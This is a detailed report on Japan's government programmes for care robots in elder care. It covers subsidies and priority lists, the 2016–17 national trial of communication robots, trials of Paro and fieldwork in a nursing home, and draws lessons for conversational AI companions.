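# Lessons from Japan's care robot programs for conversational AI in elder care

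## Care for older people in Japan and the subsidies for robots

Care robots are machines that help frail older people, or the staff who look after them, with daily tasks such as getting out of bed, walking, bathing and using the toilet. Some only monitor people or only talk to them. The Japanese government has paid companies to develop such machines since 2013 and has helped care providers buy them since 2015, because the country needs more care workers than it can recruit. Researchers and officials have studied the effort through trials, fieldwork in nursing homes, surveys and reviews. Their findings are relevant to the AI systems that companies have offered older people since about 2023, which hold open-ended conversations to keep them company, give reminders or check that they are well.

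The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (厚生労働省, the health ministry) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (経済産業省, METI) run Japan's care robot programme. The health ministry's 2015 notice to the prefectures about purchase subsidies, *「介護ロボット導入支援事業」の実施について*, defined a care robot broadly, as a device that senses its surroundings or its own state, analyses the information and acts on the result. The definition covers lifting machines as well as bed sensors that detect a resident getting up and alert the night staff. In June 2024 the two ministries removed the word "robot" from the title of their official device list, and METI now uses the English term "technologies for long-term care". Care robot is an older name for care technology, which means any device on that list, including record software.

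### Long-term care insurance and the shortage of workers

Japan has had universal long-term care insurance since 2000. Premiums and taxes finance it, and users pay a share of each bill. Assessors rate how much care each applicant needs, and people at the highest level, 5, cannot eat or use the toilet on their own. The insurance pays professional providers but not relatives who provide care at home, as the economists Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) explain in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, a study of Japanese nursing homes.

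Providers fall into three broad groups. Residential providers include nursing homes, group homes for people with dementia, and short-stay units. Day services look after people who live at home and come in for some hours. Home-visit services send helpers and nurses to people's homes. The government sets the same prices for every nursing home, so one that buys a machine cannot raise its care fees to pay for it. It has to pay from its own budget, a subsidy or, since 2024, fee supplements for providers that use care technology.

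The law also sets a minimum staffing ratio of one care worker or nurse for every three residents in residential care. Homes on average employ more staff than that. In 2023 the main type of public nursing home had 2.0 residents per worker, and private care residences had 2.6. The number of staff a home needs seems to depend more on the workload than on the law.

Those staff are hard to find. The health ministry's briefing on care-technology policy, *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), reports about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 (April 2022 to March 2023). Adding up the prefectures' estimates, the ministry expects Japan to need 2.40 million in 2026 and 2.72 million in 2040, 570,000 more than in 2022. The population aged 15 to 64, the pool of recruits, will fall from 75 million in 2020 to about 62 million in 2040, while the number of people aged 65 and over will grow from 36 million to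 39 million.

Officials worked from gloomier figures when they built the robot programme. The economy ministry (2017) projected a shortage of 680,000 care workers by 2035, with 2.95 million needed and 2.27 million available. In the same slides, it reproduced a 2014 survey on why care employers struggled to hire. Low pay came first, at 61%, followed by the physical and mental hardship of the work, at 49%, and low social standing, at 38%. Robots can ease some of the hardship, but they don't raise pay. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, according to Eggleston and colleagues, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen.

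Officials were most concerned about back pain, which affected about seven in ten care workers, but only 14.3% of those who quit named it as a reason in a health ministry survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite. Staff burden covers the time, physical strain and mental strain of care work, including any work a new device creates. It comes from both direct care, which is time with residents, and indirect work, which includes records, rounds, cleaning, set-up and coordination, and a machine may reduce the burden of one while adding to the other.

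### The priority list, 2012 to 2017

In July 2012 the cabinet adopted a national revival strategy. Under it, robot technology was to contribute to care work and create new industries, and the ministries had until the end of the fiscal year to choose which kinds of device to support. They published their choice on 22 November as *ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野* (2012), or "Priority Fields in the Use of Robot Technology for Long-term Care". A device type had to help older people do more for themselves and lighten the work of staff. It also had to meet a need that care workers and users had reported in surveys, be expected to have many users, and be a sensible use of robot technology. The ministries excluded medical devices.

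The first list had four fields and five items. The ministries expanded it to eight items in February 2014 and to thirteen in October 2017.

| Field | On the list since | What the devices do |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 2012 | A power-assist device that the care worker wears to spare the back; a free-standing machine that takes some or all of a resident's weight between bed and wheelchair |
| Mobility | 2012 (outdoors), 2014 (indoors), 2017 (wearable) | A motorised walker that pushes uphill and brakes downhill; a device that steadies someone who is standing up or walking to the toilet; a walking aid for the body |
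| Toileting | 2012, with two additions in 2017 | A movable toilet for the bedroom that seals or flushes away waste; a sensor that predicts when a person needs to go; a device that helps with clothing in the toilet |
| Monitoring | 2012 (care homes), 2014 (private homes) | A bed, room or body sensor that tells staff or family whether a person is asleep, getting up or has fallen |
| Bathing | 2014 | A device that helps a person into and out of the bath |
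| Communication | 2017 | A device that interacts with an older person by speech, sound or movement |
| Care-work support | 2017 | A system that collects and stores information from care tasks so that staff can use it |

The ministries took longest to admit machines that talk. In 2012 they listed devices to calm anxiety and agitation in dementia among the subjects for further study. In the 2014 revision they named communication robots explicitly, but again only for study. They admitted them in the 2017 revision, after a large national trial in fiscal 2016 and discussions in councils of developers and care providers about what the workplace needed.

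The dates matter because the economy ministry uses the list to decide which development projects to fund and the health ministry uses it to decide which purchases to subsidise, according to the Japan Research Institute's *ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野の改定等に係る調査* (2024), a review for the government's medical research agency. When the prefectures began to subsidise purchases in 2015, only devices for transfer, mobility, toileting, monitoring and bathing were eligible, so talking robots did not qualify. By fiscal 2018 the health ministry had added communication devices to the subsidy terms, according to WAM NET's *介護ロボット導入支援事業*.

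In the 2017 revision, the ministries also promised that if trials showed that devices improved residents' lives and lightened the work of staff, they would change care fees and the rules on staffing and equipment when the fees were next revised. By then, the ministries evidently did not expect grants alone to bring the devices into use.

### What ministers and engineers expected

Shinzo Abe became prime minister a month after the first list appeared and made robots part of his growth policy. In a speech to OECD ministers in May 2014, he described robot technology as a trump card against low productivity in services and said that Japan wanted to become a "showcase" for it. That September he convened a Robot Revolution Realisation Council. Two of its seventeen members ran care services, and five came from Honda, IHI, Yaskawa, Komatsu and Mitsubishi Electric. The government turned the council's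 work into its New Robot Strategy in February 2015, with a plan for 100 billion yen of public and private investment across all robot sectors over five years.

For care, the strategy set targets for 2020, which the economy ministry listed in *我が国のロボット介護機器に関する施策について* (2015):

- a domestic market for care robots worth 50 billion yen a year;
- a rise from 59.8% to 80% in the share of people who would want to use a robot when caring for someone;
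- a rise from 65.1% to 80% in the share who would want their carers to use one on them;
- no more lifting that puts care workers at high risk of back injury.

The market target was ambitious but modest compared with the forecasts of the time. The EU-Japan Centre's *Human Assistant Robotics in Japan* (2016) cites a prediction that sales of nursing care robots would grow from 16.7 billion yen in 2015 to 404.3 billion in 2035. More importantly, the targets cover sales, opinions and one kind of injury risk, but not how many homes use a device or still use it a year after purchase. Polls on whether people would accept a robot don't show whether they would keep using one once they had to clean it, charge it and fetch it from a cupboard.

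The strategy also promised more flexible reviews of the equipment that long-term care insurance covers. The government had held these reviews once every three years. Under the strategy, companies could apply at any time and the responsible committees would meet as needed (Cabinet Secretariat, 2015).

*ロボット介護機器開発・導入促進事業（開発補助事業）研究基本計画* (2016), the economy ministry's plan for the development grants, gave three reasons why firms were not making care robots: they could not see a market, the products needed special care in development, and users' views rarely reached the developers. The ministry had also concluded that Japanese firms built sophisticated, expensive machines in small numbers, far from what care homes needed. It responded with the slogan "simple, cheap, in quantity". One of its officials, interviewed in the trade magazine Dentsu-ho, asked how many people could afford a care robot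 at 10 million yen, and preferred a power suit at 100,000 yen.

Officials did not promise that robots would replace staff. A METI official told a reporter in 2018 that robots "can't replace humans, but they can save time and labor", in a story carried by the Lincoln Daily News. Workers would spend the saved time on other tasks. The trials and fieldwork would have to show whether robots save time and where that time goes.

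### Who pays for what

A device passes through several hands before it reaches a resident, and a different body pays at each point.

The economy ministry funds the development of care robots. It budgeted 2.39, 2.55, 2.55, 2.0 and 1.64 billion yen for fiscal 2013 to 2017, about 11.1 billion in total. From 2015 the money went through AMED, the state's medical research agency. A company making a device on the priority list could recover half its costs, or two-thirds if it was a small or medium-sized firm, up to 100 million yen. Reviewers decided at fixed "stage gates" which projects should continue. Part of the budget paid for safety standards and test methods. At a centre in Tsukuba, engineers test for physical dangers by checking whether a machine tips over, how hard it strikes a dummy in a collision, and whether radio waves interfere with its controls. A successor programme started with 1.1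 billion yen for fiscal 2018, according to AMED's *Project to Promote the Development and Standardization of Robotic Devices*.

The health ministry takes over at the prototype stage. It arranges for care homes to try unfinished devices and report back, has care professionals advise the makers, and publicises the results. From fiscal 2016 it also brought developers and care providers together before a device had been designed.

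To buy robots, the provider then applies to its prefecture for a subsidy from a regional fund for medical and long-term care. The state contributes two-thirds of the money and the prefecture the rest. The provider submits a plan listing its goals, the models it wants and the effects it expects, and the prefecture judges the plan and pays part of the price. Eggleston and colleagues report that in the first years the subsidy typically covered half the cost of a robot up to 100,000 yen (about 1,000 US dollars), and that prefectures granted it first come, first served until they reached a planned number of robots. By fiscal 2018, 36 of the 47 prefectures were taking part.

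The subsidy covered half the cost of a device up to a ceiling of 100,000 yen, so it reached the full half only for devices that cost 200,000 yen or less. A care home that bought a transfer machine for 600,000 yen paid 500,000 yen of it. In April 2018 the ceiling rose to 300,000 yen, and the same home would have paid 300,000 yen. The 2018 terms also limited the number of subsidised devices to one for every ten places in residential care and one for every twenty in home-based services. Public money now covers up to four-fifths of the price.

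For a short time the state was far more generous. It set aside 5.3 billion yen in a supplementary budget and, according to programme slides published by the Cabinet Office, paid the full price of devices costing more than 200,000 yen, up to 3 million yen per provider. According to the Lincoln Daily News story, 5.2 billion yen went to 5,000 facilities in the year to March 2017, or roughly a million yen each. The slides also describe a scheme in which municipalities lent monitoring devices to families. A home that got its machine for free did not have to decide whether it was worth paying for until it had to cover the upkeep.

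Care providers have had to pay for upkeep themselves. Osaka Prefecture's subsidy rules for the year to March 2024 excluded initial set-up, insurance, maintenance and support contracts, delivery, internet charges, sales tax, and the tablets, phones and monitors on which staff read a device's output. Yamagata Prefecture excluded maintenance, internet charges, building work and the disposal of old equipment. It required leases to run for at least three years but counted only the first year's payments as an eligible cost. Both prefectures helped pay for Wi-Fi for monitoring devices. Neither prefecture's list of eligible costs includes the hours that staff spend learning to use a machine, fetching it, cleaning it and putting it away. These rules are more recent and more generous than those for the first subsidies, so homes are unlikely to have fared better in 2015.

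On balance, these payments favour buying robots over continuing to use them. The subsidy gives a home no further incentive after the purchase, and a home that stops using the device saves the maintenance fee and staff time.

### Introduced, used, abandoned

Reading any Japanese figure on care robots requires distinguishing uptake, continued use and abandonment. Uptake is the share of care providers that report having introduced a device, whether or not they still use it. Continued use means that staff or residents still use the device at a later date. Abandonment means that a provider introduced a device and no longer uses it.

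Official surveys mostly measure uptake. The health ministry's questionnaire sorts providers into those that have introduced a type of device, those that have not, and those that gave no answer, so a lifting machine put into storage after a month counts the same as one that staff use every morning. Even uptake data was scarce in the early years. According to the Lincoln Daily News, the government had no data in March 2018 on how many care facilities used robots. The Care Work Foundation, which surveys care employers every year, had begun to ask about robots in 2016.

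Staff may use a device only when someone has a free half hour, or they may include it in the care program, the plan of what they do with a resident each day. A device in the care program has a set time, a purpose and a person responsible for it. Uptake figures do not distinguish between these two kinds of use.

### Scripted robots and conversational AI

Of the devices on the list, communication robots are the most similar to the AI systems now entering elder care. Some communicate without words, such as Paro, a robot seal with soft fur that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it or speaks to it. Others, such as the humanoid Pepper, can speak. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* opens with a photograph of residents in a Tokyo nursing home copying Pepper's movements in an afternoon exercise session.

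Before generative AI, most of what such robots said was scripted. The robot recognised a word or phrase and played the reply that developers had written for it. If a resident asked something the developers had not foreseen, she got a stock phrase, a reply to some other question, or silence. In its 2015 slides, the economy ministry noted that machines could answer single questions from known information but struggled to reply naturally from the context of a conversation or from what a speaker left unsaid. It listed the problem as a research topic for the next generation of robots.

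Large language models have since solved much of that problem. Such a model learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue, and it generates each reply from the conversation so far. It can recall the name of a daughter the resident mentioned ten minutes ago, or keep up when the resident changes the subject. A conversational AI companion is a system that uses such a model to talk with an older person for company, reminders or check-ins, through a robot, doll, speaker, phone call or app.

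Replacing scripted replies with a language model removes one reason for a resident to tire of a talking robot, which is that it has few things to say. The provider still has to decide who sets the robot up, who pays for the connection and how it fits into the day. The change also removes a safeguard that nobody had much reason to notice. A care manager could, with some patience, read everything a scripted robot was able to say before giving it to a resident with dementia, but a language model has no such script.

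## The 2016–17 national trial of communication robots

The government tested communication robots before it put them on the priority list in October 2017. The aim was to find out what a communication robot needs to be useful in care. AMED chose 19 models, nearly all already on sale, and in May 2016 invited care facilities to try them. Researchers at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) wrote the protocol and analysed the data, and Yayoi Okawa published the results for the institute in *介護分野におけるコミュニケーションロボットの活用に関する大規模実証試験報告書* (2017).

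AMED's call for facilities, *「ロボット介護機器開発に関する調査」に係る実証試験実施施設の募集* (2016), set the trial's terms. Public money covered the purchase or rental of the robots, up to about 25 million yen per facility, but not staff time. Facilities applied for the models they wanted, though the agency could ask them to take a different one. Makers supplied and serviced the robots but could not take part in the trial or see the facilities' raw data. Robots had to have a physical body, so a character on a tablet screen did not qualify.

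### Who took part and what staff measured

Twenty-nine lead organisations ran the trial in 96 facilities, including 43 private care residences, 22 public nursing homes, four day services and two hospitals. All participants were 65 or over and receiving care. AIST excluded people with dementia and people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, because participants had to understand the robot well enough to communicate with it. The researchers also excluded people who might recover without help, such as those who had a stroke or fracture in the previous six months.

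The results therefore do not apply to residents with dementia, the group in which researchers have mostly tested Paro. The participants may also have been fairly independent. The 66 people who started the trial in Orix Living's 13 homes had an average age of 85.8 and an average care level of 1.85 on the five-level scale (Orix Living, 2017, *ロボット介護機器開発に関する調査*).

For the first four weeks nobody used a robot, and staff recorded how each person was doing. AIST then removed anyone who had improved during those weeks or fallen acutely ill. The remaining participants used a robot for eight weeks. Where two models served a similar purpose, the facility put the first away, waited four weeks for its effects to fade, and used the other for eight weeks. Two models had no close equivalent, so facilities kept using them.

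A doctor, nurse or certified care worker at each facility scored 59 everyday activities from the World Health Organization's classification of functioning, on a scale from 0 (does it independently anywhere) to 4 (does not do it). The scores reflected what the person did from day to day, since people often manage more in a training session than in their own room. Staff also answered three questions about what Okawa calls liveliness: how much the person moved about, how often they left the premises, and how long they spent outdoors.

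### Three kinds of robot

AIST first sorted the robots by appearance, into animals, humanoids and so on. During the trial, the researchers saw that robots of similar build had quite different effects depending on how staff used them, so they sorted them by use in care instead.

Only one model, the sensing robot, detected whether a resident was lying in bed, sitting up, getting up or leaving the room, and spoke accordingly. For example, it suggested leaving the room when someone had been in bed for more than half an hour. Staff could also set it to send people to the dining room ten minutes before a meal.

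Reactive robots respond to touch, speech, or changes around them. Some answer with animal sounds and others with words, and a few also work as telephones. Residents can keep the smaller ones with them through the day.

Program robots take over part of a care worker's job by leading exercise classes, quizzes or reminiscence sessions at times staff choose. They were the most popular type with the facilities, and more than half of all participants used one.

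### What changed for residents

Of the 930 people who started, 866 were still taking part after eight weeks, and 296 of those had improved.

| Type of robot | Started | Finished eight weeks | Improved | Improved, share of finishers | Became livelier, share of finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 177 | 154 | 59 | 38.3% | 9.1% |
| Reactive | 236 | 224 | 76 | 33.9% | 5.4% |
| Program | 517 | 488 | 161 | 33.0% | 3.9% |
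| All | 930 | 866 | 296 | 34.2% | 5.2% |

Nearly all the gains were in everyday activities, where 280 people improved. Only 45 became livelier, and 29 of them also improved in an activity. The sensing robot did slightly better than the other types, but it also lost the largest share of its participants, 23 out of 177. If everyone who dropped out counts as not improved, the improvement rates for the three types are nearly the same, at 33.3%, 32.2% and 31.1%.

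Most of the makers promoted their robots as aids to communication, but only 64 people improved in communication. More improved in self-care, such as dressing and grooming (114), in community and social life (98), in mobility (90) and in relationships (82). Only one model had been meant to improve self-care and mobility. Okawa considered the gains in these two areas an important discovery, because they account for much of the work of care. The low communication figure may be partly because AIST had excluded the people with the greatest difficulty communicating, so the others had less room to improve.

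In her account, the robots worked mainly by prompting. Many residents can do more than they usually do, and a well-timed suggestion gets them to do it. With practice they need less help. Her example is an 88-year-old woman who had used a wheelchair since a spinal fracture and spent the day in bed apart from meals and the toilet. In training, the woman could already walk five to seven metres if someone held her hands. After two weeks with the sensing robot, she was moving between bed and wheelchair without a care worker when the robot prompted her, and after three weeks she did so unprompted. By the eighth week she was walking to the dining room alone with a walking frame.

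The trial had no comparison group that went without a robot for the same eight weeks, so the third of participants who improved might have improved without one. The four-week run-in partly makes up for this. It removed people who were already getting better, but it kept people who had just had a bad month, some of whom would have recovered anyway. Taking part may also have affected the residents, since staff were watching them closely and writing down what they did.

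The definition of improvement was also lenient. Okawa counted any gain in the activity items or in liveliness, however small. If staff rated each of the 59 items one step too high in only 0.7% of cases, and these errors were independent, about a third of the participants would show at least one gain. Real errors are not independent, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how easily rating errors can produce a figure like 34%. Okawa did not publish how many people got worse over the same weeks, which would have helped to separate real change from noise.

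She also counted it as a gain in independence when a resident who used to act on a care worker's prompt began to act on the robot's prompt alone. This may save a care worker a trip, but the resident is doing the same things as before and would presumably need the care worker again if the robot broke down.

### The same robot in different homes

The sensing robot gave the most useful result because six organisations each tried the same model on at least 20 people. The shares of residents who improved at the six organisations were 81.5%, 57.7%, 50.0%, 31.6%, 13.9% and 4.5% (equivalent to one person in 22).

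Okawa reviewed the care each organisation had provided and concluded that the care program explained the difference in results. The two organisations with the lowest results had installed the robot but set no goals for the residents before or after it arrived. They also did not change individual care programs or the unit's routine.

The best organisation reorganised its care around the robot. When the robot suggested going to the dining room, staff received a notification with sound and pictures on their phones or a staff room computer. Someone then checked whether the resident had set off and, if so, whether she was walking safely. The staff also realised that residents would soon go back to their rooms if they had nothing to do, so they put books, newspapers, videos and tea things in the day room, asked residents to help tidy the tables, and held film shows. They wrote all this into the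 care program as planned work with goals.

A smaller comparison suggests the same thing. In three facilities, 28 people tried two reactive robots that made animal sounds. One was mid-sized and usually stayed in the day room, and the other was small enough to sit on the lap of someone in a wheelchair. Three people improved with the larger robot and ten with the smaller. Okawa thought size mattered only because a small robot can go everywhere with its user. Where staff kept the smaller robot with the resident nearly all day and used it to encourage activities, 7 of 13 people improved, compared with 3 of 15 where staff brought it out at set times. These groups are too small to rule out chance. Okawa noted that the cheaper robot had done better. She did not name the two robots, but they may have been a toy cat and the more sophisticated Paro, which Orix Living's homes had compared in a crossover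 trial.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the care-program explanation. The staff who rated the residents also ran the program, and staff who have set goals for a resident will look harder for progress than staff who have only installed a robot. Some of the gap between 81.5% and 4.5% may therefore come from the ratings. The bigger problem is that the best organisation changed so much besides introducing the robot. A home that furnished its day room, gave residents small jobs and followed up whenever someone had been in bed too long might have achieved much of the improvement without a robot. Okawa would answer that staff alone can hardly prompt people that often and at the right moment. That is plausible, but testing it would require a group with the new care program and no robot.

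Whatever caused the gains in the best-performing organisation, the lesson for buyers is that the robot alone did not produce them in the worst.

### What staff got out of it

One facility used all three types of robot in separate units, and AIST searched its care records and meeting notes for remarks about staff burden. The numbers for its sensing robot match those of the best organisation, so the two are very likely the same.

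| Type of robot | Residents who improved | Staff whose burden fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 22 of 27 (81.5%) | 4 of 43 (9.3%) |
| Reactive | 7 of 19 (36.8%) | 10 of 14 (71.4%) |
| Program | 16 of 43 (37.2%) | 16 of 36 (44.4%) |

The robot associated with the most improvement in residents eased the burden on the fewest staff. Staff had to work out the new care programs, which was difficult and took time, and then give residents the extra help they needed as they became more active. Many still said the work was rewarding because they could see residents getting better.

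The reactive and program robots gave care workers practical relief. Ten no longer had to lead exercises or recreation, and five no longer had to think up activities for the sessions. Six did not have to watch a resident for a short while, so they could do something else.

These numbers come from one facility and from whatever staff wrote down, and AIST did not time their work. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with one of Okawa's arguments, that robots make better care possible without adding to the burden of staff. Staff did more work in the units where residents improved most. She expected the extra work to be worthwhile later, once residents needed less help, but she had no figures on whether it was.

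This affects uptake because a manager who wants to save staff time would choose a reactive or program robot from this table, while one who wants residents out of bed would choose the sensing robot and have to find the staff hours it requires. AMED paid for the robots in the trial but not for those hours.

### Longer use, and what put residents off

The sensing robot had no rival model to swap with, so some facilities used it for 24 weeks. The share of residents who had improved rose from 31.9% on day 24 to 38.3% on day 56, 41.7% on day 112 and 53.9% on day 168, while the number of participants fell from 163 to 76. Among the 76 who stayed to the end, the share was already 53.9% on day 56 and did not change after that. The overall rise after day 56 therefore came from losing people who were doing less well, or whose organisations stopped earlier.

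Results also differed between organisations. In the best one, 92.3% of those who stayed showed improvement at day 112. In the worst, one person showed improvement at day 56 and nobody did at day 112.

Okawa warned that people get bored when a robot always uses the same phrase. Repetitive or badly timed prompts could do more harm than good, and some residents could turn against the robot. She recommended that makers vary the wording and keep the settings simple enough for busy staff to adjust. She also thought many of the robots were hard for older people to understand. Age-related hearing loss affects high-pitched sounds first, so a robot needs a voice whose pitch staff can lower, and it should speak slowly in short phrases.

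A language model would solve the repetition, but it cannot determine when to speak without information on what the resident is doing. In the trial, that information came from the bed sensor.

### Later Japanese trials

A controlled study, supported by AMED, followed soon afterwards. *Enhancing older people's activity and participation with socially assistive robots* (Obayashi, Kodate and Masuyama, 2018) reports its results for 67 people in five Japanese nursing homes over 24 weeks. The study used three types of robot, with personal care plans and targets based on the same WHO classification as the national trial. People with robots improved more on their targeted activities than the control group, with statistically significant gains in communication, self-care and social life. This is better evidence that robots can contribute something, although the study was a small quasi-experiment without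 full random assignment. It also tested robots within a care plan, the condition under which they were found to work in the national trial.

Kanagawa Prefecture, south of Tokyo, tried communication robots in its 2024 care device testing programme. According to the prefecture's *介護事業所募集Ｑ＆Ａ* (2024), care providers could not choose the model or number of robots, which were on loan until March 2025 at the latest. *介護ロボット実用化促進事業委託における集計及び分析業務* (2025), by Kanagawa University of Human Services, analysed data that another organisation had collected. It used the WHO-5, a five-item wellbeing questionnaire scored out of 25, on which a score below 13 suggests possible depression. Robot users' average score rose from 14.2 to 15.2 and their likelihood of scoring below 13 fell by 20 percentage points, but neither change was statistically significant.

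The university's analysts acknowledged that some outcomes had few observations and that the facilities had volunteered. They also noted that the data covered only facilities that had introduced devices, so a change could have had another cause. The follow-up lasted about six weeks. A one-point rise could reflect a modest benefit or none.

*介護施設における高齢者の ADL を支援するコミュニケーションロボットの研究開発* (Hayashi, 2024) describes another project, also funded by AMED, which the company Himika ran between 2021 and 2024. When a robot talks to one person, that person feels obliged to answer, so Himika had three robots chat among themselves about the news, old times or the season. Residents could listen, join in or sing along as they liked.

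Reviewers found the first version's voices hard to make out and its speech recognition poor. In five-day tests in three care organisations, residents brightened up at the robots' movements and expressions but understood little of their speech. High voices, fast speech and dialect had been difficult to follow, so the developers switched to low, slow voices and standard Japanese. They also added pictures and quizzes on a tablet. Comprehension improved considerably, according to Hayashi.

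The project also compared different numbers of robots. Residents gave low ratings to a single robot and to a video of three robots, and high ratings to two or three real ones, so the company chose two to save money. When the manufacturer stopped making the robot it had been using, the company had to develop another, which recognised faces and addressed residents by name. These findings come from a developer's five-day tests of its own product, which cannot show whether residents were still listening a month later. Hayashi said the remaining problem was getting many older people to use the system.

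The Japan Research Institute (2025), in *ロボット介護機器の社会実装に向けたエビデンス基盤構築のための調査*, reviewed for AMED what developers and public bodies had shown about each kind of care technology. For communication devices, it found short trials that each used a different measure, and none that had tested quality of life or whether the devices reduced the time staff spend on dementia care. The most recent trial it listed was a 2023 test by the IT company Mitsubishi Research Institute DCS, in which 32 users of a health facility for older people exercised with a robot. They kept up their walking ability and came to like the robot more, but the company found no evidence that the robot saved staff any work.

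### Controlled trials of Paro

Paro has by far the most evidence outside the government's trials, and that evidence comes from the group that AIST left out. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* covers 20 studies with 1,672 participants, and 16 of the studies used Paro. Sessions mostly lasted 10 minutes to an hour and usually took place two or three times a week, over periods of 4 to 32 weeks. Only seven studies checked whether any effect lasted.

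The trials are most encouraging on agitation and mood. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* reproduces results from Ong and colleagues, who pooled 14 studies, mostly of social robots, with 1,256 participants. Agitation fell by 0.38 standard deviations, usually considered a small to moderate effect. Positive mood rose by 0.43 and social interaction by 0.49, though the rise in social interaction was only just statistically significant. Cognition, anxiety, depression and quality of life did not change measurably.

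*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports less certain results for agitation. It pools four randomised trials of Paro with 484 people and finds a similar effect, 0.32, but the confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.71 and so includes no effect. The largest trial, by Moyle and colleagues, found no significant difference between Paro and usual care among 271 people. Petersen and colleagues found a significant difference among 61 people, and Jøranson and colleagues found a reduction that persisted at follow-up. Because the largest trial found little effect and these smaller ones found more, the true effect is probably nearer the low end.

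Evidence on quality of life is even more limited. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* lists seven robot studies in people with dementia. Two found a significant improvement, and another found a significant decline in a group with Paro.

*The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* summarises two relevant studies. In a pilot trial with 43 people, Pu and colleagues gave Paro to residents with dementia and chronic pain. Observers saw fewer signs of pain and the residents needed less medication on demand, but the staff's pain ratings did not change, nor did agitation, anxiety or depression. The other study used the talking robots Cota and Palro. Quality of life improved, more so in people with moderate or severe dementia than in those with mild dementia. If that result holds up, AIST excluded some of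 the people who would have benefited most from a talking robot.

In most Paro trials, a person brings the robot and often leads the session. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* tested what happens when residents with dementia use it on their own. It randomly assigned six group homes, with 85 participants, to one or three of these sessions a week for a month. In the homes with three sessions, caregivers' reported burden from residents' symptoms fell by 3.29 points, which was statistically significant. The symptoms themselves eased by 1.98 points, which was not. Six is a small number of homes for a trial that randomises whole homes, and there was no comparison group without Paro. The results resemble those in AIST's staff table, where reactive robots relieved most of the staff and about a third of the residents improved.

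## Fieldwork in nursing homes that tried robots

The national trial measured what residents did before and after a robot arrived, but it recorded little about the work involved in having one there. The anthropologist James Wright studied that work firsthand. Between 2016 and 2020 he did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan, including three months with engineers at AIST, the institute that analysed the national trial, and seven months in a nursing home that tried three robots. He wrote about the home in a 2019 article and in the book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), whose title is a reply to two earlier Japanese books called *Robots Will Save Japan*.

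### The home and the method

Wright gives the home the pseudonym Sakura. It is a public nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture, which at the time had 80 residents and 37 care staff, about half of them temporary or part-time. According to Wright's 2019 article, the residents' average age was 89 and their average care level was 3.9 out of 5. Almost all had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs. The residents were much frailer than the people in the national trial.

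Wright watched how staff worked before the robots arrived. He then followed the trials of the lifting machine Hug, the seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper, and observed the home again after the robots were gone. Each trial lasted six weeks, according to Allison's (2024) review of the book in *Pacific Affairs*. Wright had no comparison home and no scores, so he could not measure the size of any effect. He did see small tasks that staff never write down, which AIST's search of written records would have missed.

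The engineers at AIST, by contrast, worked in quiet rooms with statistics on everyday activities, and Allison notes that nobody there asked care workers for their views. Wright said that when some of the makers visited Sakura, they did not talk to residents and spoke only to male staff, although most of the care workers were women. He also found that few engineers shared the government's grand vision. They wanted to get on with their own projects, and one told Wright he did not know whether robots were a practical solution.

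### Hug

Hug is a lifting machine that takes a resident's weight during a move, for example from bed to wheelchair. Marshall (2023), in a review for *Anthropology & Aging*, compares it to a small forklift. Sakura seemed an ideal place for it because staff lifted residents by hand, a resident who needed lifting had to be lifted eight times a day, and 86% of the staff complained of back pain. Allison mentions 400 lifts a day. This must be the total for the home, because one worker on an eight-hour shift would have to lift somebody every 72 seconds, while fifty residents lifted eight times each would make 400.

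The staff rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than they rejected either of the other robots. Some of their reasons were practical. A care worker had to fetch the machine and push it to the resident before every lift. It was too big for some rooms and corridors, where it held up other people. It also adapted poorly to differences in residents' bodies.

The other part concerned what lifting meant to them. Staff talked, joked and gossiped with residents while they moved them, and many regarded this as a good part of the job. They told Wright they wanted to care with their own hands. Wright recalled, in a conversation with Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, that one said the machine moved older people around "like a piece of luggage". Many staff had cared for a relative before taking up care work, or had wanted to, and Wright thought this had shaped their idea of what care should be.

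The staff at Sakura preferred to lift by hand even though they had sore backs. Officials had assumed that people with sore backs would welcome a lifting machine.

### Paro

Residents liked Paro best of the three robots. Some cuddled it and talked to it, and Allison writes that some actively welcomed it.

The most detailed case is a woman Wright calls Ito, who had dementia and was fond of animals. She wanted to eat with Paro and take it back to her room to be alone with it, and she spoke to other people less often. Some staff thought the robot stimulated her, while others worried that it made her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw into her room and her own world.

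Wright notes that other researchers had seen similar attachments among people with advanced dementia. In a case the anthropologist Cathrine Hasse described in 2013, staff had to reorganise their routines to watch the person more carefully. Staff who are unsure how a robot seal affects a resident have to monitor that too, even when she is absorbed in it and may seem to need less attention.

### Pepper

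Sakura used Pepper for recreation, mainly exercise. One of its programs was a routine devised by the head of a leisure research centre. The home's director had high hopes for Pepper. He dismissed Kabochan, a talking doll he had seen at an exhibition, as good for publicity but "not a real robot". He wanted Pepper to sing the national anthem or local songs to impress residents and staff, but the trial model did not let anyone choose the songs.

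Residents at Sakura already enjoyed frequent karaoke, weekly music therapy and visits from a volunteer choir, so Pepper was competing with these. According to Marshall's summary of Wright's findings, the robots were of little value to residents unless staff also took part, so a session led by a robot still needed a care worker.

Robots that led sessions had done better in the national trial, perhaps because the participants there could follow spoken instructions. Most of Sakura's residents probably needed someone beside them to encourage and guide them.

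### Why the home did not keep them

The director concluded that none of the robots had saved enough of his staff's time, and the home returned them. Cost also counted against the robots, because a home that still needs the same number of staff must pay for a robot on top of their wages.

Neither he nor his staff objected to technology in general. They already used iPads to keep records, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners. Wright's explanation is that these did a job care workers did not want to do.

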